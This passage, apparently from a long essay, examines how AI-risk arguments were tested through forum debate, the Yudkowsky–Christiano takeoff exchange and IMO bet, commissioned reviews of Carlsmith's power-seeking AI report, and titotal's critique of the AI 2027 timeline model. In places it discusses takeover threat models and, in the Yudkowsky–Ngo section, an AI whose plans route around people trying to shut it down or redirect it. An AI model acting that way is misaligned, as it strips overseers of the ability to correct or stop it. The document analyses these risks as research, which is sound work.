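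The superforecasters' median probability for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, was 70 percent. The experts' median was 62 percent and the public's was 35. The superforecasters and experts both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

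## What forum arguments settled and what they did not

People have argued about AI risk for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), without being recruited and paid to do so as the Forecasting Research Institute's participants were. LessWrong is a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well, and the EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement. Both sites publish thesis-driven essays and exploratory maps with replies underneath, so readers can see how well a text holds up to informed public objections.

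### A rule against persuading

The commenting guidelines on LessWrong begin with "Aim to explain, not persuade", and the EA Forum asks people to "inform, rather than persuade". On LessWrong the principle also affects how many people see a post. Members can write about almost anything on a personal blog, but the home page doesn't show personal blogs by default. Moderators promote a post to the front page if it is relevant to the site's main interests, will still matter in a few years and tries to explain. They were already keeping persuasive calls to action on personal blogs in 2018, according to *1/9/2018 Update* (2018). The EA Forum applies the principle more loosely, and setting out facts and considerations improves a post's chances of reaching its front page.

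In 2022, *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* tested the rule by offering money for paragraphs and one-liners that would show policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers why AI safety matters. The organizers asked for sound arguments but also thought it essential to "convince relevant stakeholders sooner rather than later". A LessWrong member called the project "epistemically absolutely awful" because it rewarded arguments for being convincing instead of true, paid only for arguments on one side and asked for one-liners. The moderators had put the announcement on the front page without much thought, and they moved it to a personal blog after this complaint.

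The announcement asked other people to persuade the public about AI, but did not try to do so itself. A moderator acknowledged this and applied the principle anyway, adding that the move was not a judgement on whether the contest would do good. The critic hadn't wanted the post removed either, and thought a mild stigma would discourage such contests except when they were clearly worthwhile.

One entry in the comments illustrates the critic's worry. It told policymakers that experts on average put the chance of extinction from unaligned AI this century at "10-20% (?)" (question mark in the original). The median expert in that year's forecasting tournament said 3 percent. The organizers did check facts before publishing the best entries.

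The argument for the rule is that careful readers discount filtered evidence. If some posts give the writer's real reasons and others give whatever reasons persuade best, readers who can't tell them apart have to discount them all. The argument against it is that people who refuse to persuade leave others to persuade the public. One commenter thought that if the world's survival depended on politics, the people who knew the arguments best ought to make them persuasive. Another observed that most movements have people working full time on slogans. A third replied that this reasoning would excuse anything movements commonly do, including expelling dissenters.

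Commenters also proposed ways to make the contest fairer. One suggestion was to pay for the best arguments against AI risk too, which might have impressed sceptics more. Opponents said that the two sets of arguments might cancel out, and that the contest existed to spread a conclusion rather than debate it. Another suggestion was to test whether people who read an entry could then answer questions the way a person worried about AI would, which would have rewarded entries for being understood, whether or not readers agreed with them.

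The rule seems a reasonable compromise because it makes persuasion less visible without banning it. The contest still drew more than 800 entries. In the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, the organizers released roughly the best tenth, which they chose with help from 29 volunteers. They had planned to test the arguments on each audience, but when a reader asked for a ranking, they said they didn't have enough data to rank the top 80 or so. The contest therefore produced many arguments but little evidence about which ones work. The organizers offered their next $20,000 for explainers that drew on several sources, and said they would not reward work they believed to be false or misleading.

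### Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo and Christiano

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky and Soares discussed AI with researchers from other organizations on the chat service Discord, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Richard Ngo (at OpenAI by the time of publication), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Rohin Shah of DeepMind among the participants. Each participant argued for a thesis, but they also tried to find out where they disagreed, which is usually the purpose of an exploratory map.

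Ngo and Yudkowsky went first, with Soares moderating. They discussed "pivotal acts", actions that would prevent any future AI system from destroying the world. According to MIRI's guide to the series, Yudkowsky thought that every pivotal act likely to work needs an AI that searches through possible courses of events and selects the ones that score highest. He called this consequentialism and considered it very dangerous by default. Soares compared such an AI to a laser that must hit a distant target despite fog and mirrors. He thought it unnatural to ask for an AI whose plans correct for every disturbance except people trying to shut it down or redirect it.

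Ngo doubted that the idea of consequentialism helped much in predicting what real systems would do. He expected narrower AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research, and hoped developers could train it by rewarding good work on limited tasks. When he and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion, Ngo confirmed that he had a related objection to Yudkowsky's views on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended both ideas as useful abstractions that apply to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply. Their disagreement about AI was partly about how far to trust abstract arguments. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also disagreed about this.

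Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, so Christiano was predicting several years of extraordinary growth before growth became faster still. His main reason was that before anyone can build an extremely powerful machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable.

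Yudkowsky commented on the essay section by section in the chat before he and Christiano debated it directly. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone. He argued that an early version of a technology can contain nearly all the right ideas and still have almost no effect. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if the figure is 1.001. Humans evolved from animals much like chimpanzees, but no chimpanzee has traveled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Yudkowsky also thought regulation would keep early AI systems from transforming the economy, however capable they were.

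Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so large gains remained for it to reach by chance. Companies, he argued, are trying to make AI useful and will take each small improvement as soon as they can. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander wrote that this persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee comparison much weight. But he thought Yudkowsky and Christiano both sometimes fell into "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, the other compares it to the atomic bomb, and neither comparison proves anything.

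The exchange cleared up some misunderstandings. Readers who took Christiano for a confident gradualist learned that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. His essay had described believers in fast takeoff as expecting growth to leap from 3 to 3,000 percent a year, but Yudkowsky expected no visible acceleration before the end. Some misunderstanding remained. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't explain the purpose of one section of the essay in a way Christiano would accept.

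Some readers moved towards Yudkowsky's view after the debate. On Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's claim about doubling times fell by about 4 percent, to 69 percent. In a small survey, the median answer went from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). As with the Munk Debate, these changes can't show which side was right.

### Finding something to bet on

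Without an agreed test, the participants had to decide for themselves what each new result meant. In a later log, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed recent AI news. Yudkowsky called one item "an iota of evidence for Paul". He thought another, a report that a system had learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view if true.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both wanted predictions that would show whose view was better, but good ones were hard to find. Alexander wrote that their two worlds "look the same until you are dead". Yudkowsky listed events he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he expected the dangerous period to arrive before anyone spent that much. He was willing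 to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement about whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. When someone mentioned that the Metaculus forecast was about 8 percent, Yudkowsky said his was at least 16. Christiano started at 4 percent, but then he looked through ten years of past exams and realized that four correct answers out of six were sometimes enough for gold, so a machine might succeed by getting an easy year. He raised his figure to 8 percent and kept 4 percent for a separate prediction, that an AI system would solve the hardest problem on one of the exams.

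In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind about the larger questions. The last column in this table is calculated from his other figures, using the rule that a person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later.

| | Before | If AI wins gold | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's chance of transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% |
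| Christiano's chance of a hard (fast) takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28% |
| Weight on Yudkowsky, for someone who trusted both equally | 50% | 67% | 48% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did, so a gold would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence (log₂ 2 = 1). If there were no gold, the result would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first recommended this update in the body of the post. After a commenter objected that it was far too strong for a question neither man had studied much, he moved it to a footnote and agreed that readers might reasonably update only a little.

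His figures for takeoff imply that he gave AI a 13 percent chance of winning gold if takeoff would be hard, and a 6 percent chance if it wouldn't. A gold medal would therefore surprise him either way, and would be only 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard. He also listed reasons why the bet hardly tested his theory. He expected smooth progress mainly in areas that attract a lot of money and effort, but few people had invested in machines that prove theorems, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

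### What the gold medals settled

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered and that the Olympiad certified its result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model. There had been some confusion about whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year. Christiano had asked, on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the system be required to exist before the contest. He confirmed the result when the market resolved to yes.

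Yudkowsky therefore won, although he had given what happened only a 16 percent chance. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent. Christiano's forecast was about the same as that of the experts in the 2022 tournament. Both men underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, but Yudkowsky did so by less.

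The medals were also weaker evidence about AI progress than they seemed. The research group Epoch AI points out in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the two systems solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. A coach of the American team rated none of the five harder than medium. The sixth, which neither system solved, was exceptionally hard, and by the coach's ratings only one other exam since 2000 had been so lopsided. AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the first five, so Epoch AI thought the main advance was in reliability. Christiano had been right to worry about a lucky set of problems, and his forecast about the hardest problem did better that year than his forecast about gold.

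It is also unclear which theory of takeoff the result favours. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on the smooth scaling of machine learning. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, was most impressed by OpenAI's statement that it had used only general-purpose techniques and had not built a model specially for the Olympiad. Christiano's side of the 2021 debate held that language models like GPT-3 were already essentially the technology for AGI and would improve steadily with more computing power. A general-purpose language model that wins gold fits this view at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's. When the market resolved, one reader of the original post said they had "lost track" of the underlying disagreement.

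### Stories as arguments

Yudkowsky also complained that "Takeoff Speeds" never described how its prediction could come true. It didn't explain what kind of AI would double the world economy in four years, or why nobody would build a more general system in the meantime. A writer who tells a story has to explain who adopts the new technology and how it gets past regulators, which can expose assumptions that an abstract argument hides. But Yudkowsky had also noticed that when he sketched a possible sequence of events, people treated that exact sequence as his whole case and thought they could refute him by changing a detail.

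By January 2026 a critic on the EA Forum was making nearly the opposite complaint, that writers about AI risk were presenting stories as evidence. The critic called this a narrative argument, in which a chain of events seems probable because it makes a coherent story, although someone could write another story with a different ending. The critic's main examples were *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book includes a parable that supported two quite different conclusions. In it, alchemists keep trying to make gold from lead although the king will execute those who fail, along with their villages. The critic first took the gold to stand for superintelligence, an impossible goal that would bankrupt the companies pursuing it, but Yudkowsky and Soares had meant it to stand for alignment, and the king for an AI that kills everyone.

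The critic is right that a story's coherence is poor evidence that it is probable, but a story doesn't have to be probable to be useful in an argument. Yudkowsky told his stories mainly as counterexamples. If someone claims that a technology's early versions must account for a large share of its eventual impact, one possible sequence of events in which they don't is enough to refute the claim. It is a mistake for a reader to treat such a counterexample as a forecast, or for a writer to encourage that reading.

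Stories can also hide assumptions. Another EA Forum member complained that stories of AI takeover tend to skip practical questions, such as how the AI gets access to a laboratory, whether its designs work the first time and what happens when people cut the power. Still, a reader can probably spot such a gap more easily in a story than in a general claim that a superintelligent system would find a way to win.

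The two sides also accused each other of using rhetoric. In 2025 a volunteer critic who writes as titotal published a technical critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. Some defenders of the scenario objected more to the critique's tone than to its mathematics, citing the word "bad" and an apparent wish to lower the scenario's prestige. One commenter answered that *AI 2027* had come with a media campaign and a gripping story, so anyone who disapproved of seeking influence this way should disapprove of both the critique and the scenario. The commenter distrusted emotional storytelling as a "symmetric weapon", one that works as well for false claims as for true ones. A defender replied that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on the scenario before the publicity began, but neither convinced the other. The demand for consistency is fair, but the argument about tone had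 no bearing on whether the model was sound.

The discussion settled one factual question. Members of the *AI 2027* team explained that they had written the scenario and the supporting research in parallel over several months, rather than generating the scenario from the timeline model as many readers had assumed. They used the model mostly as a check, and it took about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. The scenario therefore depends less on the model than critics or admirers might think, so the model gives it less support and an error in the model does it less damage.

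### Who takes part and who votes

Forum discussions can show that an argument has a flaw, or that two people misunderstood each other. They are a poor guide to how many informed people find an argument convincing, because participants select themselves. If 30 percent of an essay's readers are convinced, and they are five times as likely as the others to comment, they will make up 68 percent of the commenters. The 2021 conversations were even more selective. Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano all worked on AI safety, so anything they agreed on might still seem doubtful to an economist or an engineer who had never thought of joining.

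Members of the EA Forum have argued about whether social pressure makes people more worried about AI. One suspected that it does, because people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often became more worried. Another replied that the danger sounds so much like science fiction that people may need time and company to take it seriously. Either explanation would produce the same pattern, and forum members could not run a randomized experiment to test them.

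Votes are hard to interpret too. One reader of the post on narrative arguments said in one sentence that they disagreed and were downvoting it as unhelpful. LessWrong warns newcomers that other members may quickly downvote them for breaking a norm or not knowing something the site expects them to know. An upvote can mean that a reader learned something, already agreed or enjoyed the prose, and the total doesn't show which. A well-written post that repeats what members already believe can therefore outscore a clumsy one that would have corrected them.

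Readers who know about these biases may try to correct for them. One EA Forum member found the arguments of the most worried researchers persuasive and arrived at a fairly high probability of catastrophe, then lowered it to about 5 percent because the people making the arguments were such an unusual group. The member saw that if many readers did this, worried researchers would have a reason to exaggerate their figures so that readers would end up closer to what the researchers believed.

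## What appointed and volunteer critics found

Commenters on a forum choose what to criticize, and authors can ignore them. A sponsor who wants a harder test can appoint critics and ask the author to answer them. The usual arrangement, borrowed from military exercises, has a red team attack a text, plan or forecast while a blue team, often its authors, defends it. Ideally, someone with no stake in the result then judges which objections hold. The exercise is useful only if objections that survive the defence change the text, the authors' probabilities or the sponsor's decision. If everyone writes down beforehand what they believe and what would change their minds, it is easier to check whether this happened and harder for authors to ignore the objections.

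### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, commissioned reviews of his report on power-seeking AI. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve of them, and an economist who wrote another declined to publish it. According to the instructions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's copy of the form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Open Philanthropy planned to pass the answers to Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version. Reviewers could also send remarks privately, which is useful when critics and author know each other. The process had no judge. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected reviews from 21 superforecasters.

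The table gives everyone's probabilities in percent. As in Carlsmith's own calculation, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Reviewer | 1. Possible to build | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for 4–6 together | – | – | over 77 |
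| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
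| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 (unclear) | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The twelve individual reviewers' estimates have a median of about 3 percent and a mean of about 17 percent. Only Thorstad thought strong incentives to build such systems were unlikely. The reviewers disagreed most on the fifth premise, whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow until humanity had permanently lost power. Their probabilities ranged from far below 1 percent to 95 percent.

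The product of Kokotajlo's six figures is 84 times that of Aschenbrenner's. The first and fifth premises alone account for a factor of almost 15. Aschenbrenner expected competition and correction to keep misaligned AI in check, as he thought they generally do with other misaligned agents. His example was China, which he described as having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Kokotajlo thought early, limited disasters might never come, and that governments would respond badly if they did.

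Such estimates can become outdated quickly. In August 2021, Aschenbrenner gave only a 25 percent chance that anyone could affordably build these systems by 2070. Three years later, in *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI was quite plausible by 2027.

The superforecasters' low total came from their disagreement with Carlsmith about his last three premises. Their medians for those premises multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. For the first three, their medians multiply to 42 percent, twice his 21 percent, so they thought it more likely than he did that people would want to build dangerous systems and find them hard to align. An essay arguing mainly that alignment is hard would have addressed a point they mostly accepted.

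The reviews also provide more evidence on the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel was surprised that the probabilities he gave the premises multiplied to only 0.4 percent, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent overall, partly because he distrusted the method. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, while their direct estimate was 1 percent. Part of that last gap may be an artefact, because a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. Still, people at both ends of the range got lower answers by multiplying than by estimating the overall probability directly, though this doesn't show which answer was better.

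### What Carlsmith changed

In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith partly explained why he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He had become more worried, especially about premises two to five. He also shared the concern that using many premises had lowered his estimate, and was disturbed by the amount of disagreement, which he was taking into account "hazily".

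It's hard to attribute the increase in Carlsmith's estimate to the reviews. The reviewers' median estimate was 2 percent, leaving out Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews, which joined the collection after Carlsmith's note of May 2022, yet he raised his own. If reviewers persuaded him, they were probably from the pessimistic minority, such as Soares, who had praised the report as clear and well reasoned in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

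In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' reviews had moved him somewhat toward their view. Their arguments hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to defer to their record on such long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he reasoned that if high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low numbers had to make him less worried, by an amount that depended on how strongly he had expected them. He was least inclined to defer on the sixth premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics.

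Some of the written exchanges were more productive than the numbers. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who gives an 80 percent chance that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for dangerous AI should give at least 40 percent to a million times more, because a lower number would mean claiming to know the threshold suspiciously well. Carlsmith first rejected this as a general rule, then realized he had misread it. He accepted something close to it and said he would edit his reply. His own probabilities, 65 percent for the larger increase and 25 percent for the smaller, didn't violate it. The two still disagreed about how likely such systems were to exist by 2030. Carlsmith gave 20 percent and Kokotajlo gave 50.

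Garfinkel and Carlsmith made less progress on what it means for an AI system to plan. Garfinkel considered the Go program AlphaGo with and without the search procedure that simulates future moves. He thought only the version with search was clearly planning, because it can improve a decision by computing for longer. Reviewers who disagree on this point may interpret Carlsmith's first premise differently, so two who gave the same percentage might not have been forecasting the same thing.

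The reviewers were also an unusual sample. One reader was surprised that so few of them were mainstream machine-learning researchers. Their median therefore does not measure what experts think, but their reasons and the points on which they disagreed are still informative.

### The growth curve behind *AI 2027*

Two of Carlsmith's more worried reviewers, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, went on to co-write *AI 2027*. Alongside the story, the team published a model to forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The team offered bounties for criticism. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long examination of the model and its code.

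The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. If the length at an 80 percent success rate starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

H₀ × 2^(t/T)

This is exponential growth. The authors gave about 45 percent weight to a faster, "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

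T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This can't exceed 10T, however large n becomes. The model's central value for T was 4.5 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. The formula gives meaningless answers for any later date.

A formula can fail in the long run and still be a good approximation for a few years. titotal's more serious objection was that the answer hardly depends on how capable AI is today. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a task that takes a person ten years. Counting 2,000 working hours a year, AI that starts with 15-minute tasks needs about 16 doublings to get there, which takes 37 months on this curve. AI that starts with 15-nanosecond tasks needs about 52 doublings but takes only 45 months. A starting point 60 billion times lower therefore delays the superhuman coder by eight months. If every doubling took the same amount of time, the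 delay would be more than 13 years.

One of the model's authors replied that they had chosen the curve with present-day AI in mind, and would have thought such rapid acceleration much less likely if AI had been that much weaker. That is a fair defence, but it also means that much of the forecast came from the authors' judgement that acceleration had begun or soon would, and less from METR's measurements.

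The second objection concerned how the model handled AI speeding up AI research. The model applied this speed-up to every curve, including the one labelled exponential, which therefore grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the result implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its 2024 speed, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by only 3 to 30 percent over that period.

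titotal also showed how little the data could settle. METR had only 11 data points, and two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted them almost equally well. By 2030 one of these curves reached infinity, while the other reached tasks that take a person a few months. A critic can reasonably ask why the authors preferred one curve, but the same data don't show that they were wrong.

The presentation had faults too. Members of the team had shared a graph as the prediction of *AI 2027*, but it didn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, while the model used 10 percent. After titotal raised this, Lifland plotted real runs of the model and agreed that the graph didn't represent them. In the second, more complicated method, the team had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters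 had set by hand. titotal first called the write-up false for omitting this, then found the dates in one of its tables and apologized, but still considered the write-up misleading.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal for sharing code, warning readers to expect errors and letting the original authors check the critique first. Few volunteers do this much. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts that another volunteer had already run the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set near zero, because the curve looked suspicious, but had missed many of the other problems.

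### What the authors conceded

The *AI 2027* team replied at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The team attributed most of the model's poor fit with past research speeds to a bug. Fixing that bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by the two critics, plus a few of the team's own, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

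Judged by whether anything changed, titotal's review was the most successful. Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, titotal could point to a line of code and show that it did something unintended, so no judge was needed to settle the point.

The team agreed that their case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but after more thought they wanted to give it a probability above 45 percent. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that the horizon can only become infinite with a finite amount of computing power if it grows faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks mostly need the same skills, such as making plans and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new learning than going from one minute to two. A commenter on the LessWrong version asked how they knew that tasks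 of 12 or 48 hours don't require something current systems lack.

The argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because the forecast depends on when the acceleration starts. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, the acceleration could start in 2025 or in 2045. A similar doubt already appeared in the original write-up.

They also disagreed about what a weak model is good for. titotal objected to people making life decisions based on it and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The team answered that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone deciding whether to attend law school, for example, is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, even if they don't put a number on it. The team thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. This is often true, but a reader who mistakes a detailed model for a well-tested one will give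 it more weight than the same guess stated plainly.

titotal examined only the timeline forecast, finding errors in its model, and left the events of the scenario almost untouched. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team had wanted to write a scenario that played events all the way through because they didn't think good ones existed. Kokotajlo said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 implausible. A 30 percent chance by the end of that year doesn't make it implausible. But the story's date, which was what much of the public had noticed, did lose some of its support.

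The team sent the timeline write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but Lifland thought almost none of them had looked at it. The invited critics had mostly read the scenario, which was more pleasant to read. A few forecasters did review the write-up, but the team mainly wanted their estimates for its inputs, and none of them raised titotal's objections.

### Prizes for changing a sponsor's mind

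A contest falls between appointing critics and waiting for volunteers. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for AGI and for catastrophe. It offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed them enough. This was an unusually clear test of whether criticism had worked, but FTX collapsed that November and the fund never awarded the prizes.

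Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six winners, on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI. Judges could reward an essay for changing their probabilities, clarifying a concept, or identifying a crux. Most of the winning essays gave reasons to expect less danger or later AGI, so the judges evidently didn't just reward agreement with Open Philanthropy, which was spending heavily on AI risk.

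There is little evidence that the contest changed what Open Philanthropy believed. When it announced the winners, it said that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and it didn't publish probabilities from before and after the contest. One possible sign of influence came soon after the awards, when Carlsmith listed evidence from markets among the things that had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. A first-prize essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish had argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon. But Carlsmith didn't mention the contest, and the essay had been public since January, so he may have accepted the point even if there had been no prize.

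### Team B and a red team for climate science

Governments have used appointed critics on questions with higher stakes, and the best-known case shows how the practice can go wrong. By the mid-1970s some American strategists believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, as it had underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside panels examine the same secret evidence as its analysts. The most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet intentions. Its organizers deliberately chose members who took a darker view than the CIA did.

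This panel of "Team B" concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and thought it could win a nuclear war. The panel rightly warned analysts not to assume that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans, but many of its specific claims were wrong. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when there were about 235. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one undetected. Under Bayes' rule, finding no evidence can't support a claim if finding evidence would have supported it too.

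The official estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones, though participants disputed how much of the change was due to Team B. Team B's conclusions leaked to the press within weeks, and several members later joined the Reagan administration. A Senate committee criticized the selection of members from only one part of the spectrum of opinion. No panel argued that the CIA was overestimating the threat, and nobody neutral judged the dispute, so a reader of the two reports would have seen an argument over whether to be moderately or severely alarmed.

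In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a red-team review of climate science. A red team would criticize a major assessment, a blue team would answer, and a commission would manage several rounds in public. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea. Many climate scientists objected that peer review already gives critics a chance to be heard, and that two equal teams would make a small minority look like half the field. Pruitt had also publicly doubted that carbon dioxide was a primary cause of warming, and opponents suspected that he wanted to use a public display of doubt to justify weaker rules. The White House stopped the plan.

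In 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five critics of mainstream climate science, including Koonin. The department had not appointed a blue team, so more than 85 scientists volunteered for the role and wrote a rebuttal several times as long as the report.

The objection about equal teams is weaker for AI risk, because experts disagree widely and there is no consensus assessment to undermine. The worry about who picks the critics applies just as much. An AI company could appoint sceptics of extinction risk, a safety charity could appoint people who think its estimates are too low, and both could truthfully say they had sought criticism.

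### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments on decision-making give some support for appointing critics. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk examined two ways to introduce conflict into a decision. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone, but dialectical inquiry did not do so consistently. Most of the studies used business cases in which researchers could judge fairly well which answers were good, so the results apply only indirectly to AI forecasts.

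On this evidence, a busy sponsor should fund a critique of a scenario before funding a rival scenario. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which considering a second explanation weakened people's attachment to the first, because those experiments measured strength of belief, while Schwenk's studies measured the quality of decisions.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who faced a sincere dissenter thought more originally than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate, even when the person playing the role was known to hold the assigned view. In related work, a devil's advocate led people to produce more thoughts in support of what they already believed, possibly because they felt they had done their duty by listening.

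Nemeth measured how people thought, not whether their conclusions were correct. Team B's members were sincere and still misjudged the bombers. A sponsor might get the benefit of sincere dissent without that problem by finding critics who already disagree in different directions, as Open Philanthropy did when it asked both Thorstad and Soares.

### What critics can attack

An essay like Carlsmith's gives critics a conclusion to dispute, and his six premises let them say which steps they disagreed with. They could also object to how he had divided the argument. Lifland, like Soares, thought Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach lasting safety. Lifland also suspected that the report's framing lowered everyone's estimates. Without numbers, such disagreements would have been harder to locate, since a reviewer could only have called the argument strong or weak.

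A single scenario is harder to attack, because its authors can accept that any particular event is unlikely and still defend the general picture. This may be why so much of the best criticism of *AI 2027* addressed the timeline model, which contained equations that a physicist could test on a laptop. Lifland regretted this and would have preferred more criticism of the story and of the team's work on how quickly AI would improve after the superhuman coder. Critics could have examined, for instance, whether real governments would react as slowly as those in the story, but that takes knowledge of governments and can't be checked by running code.

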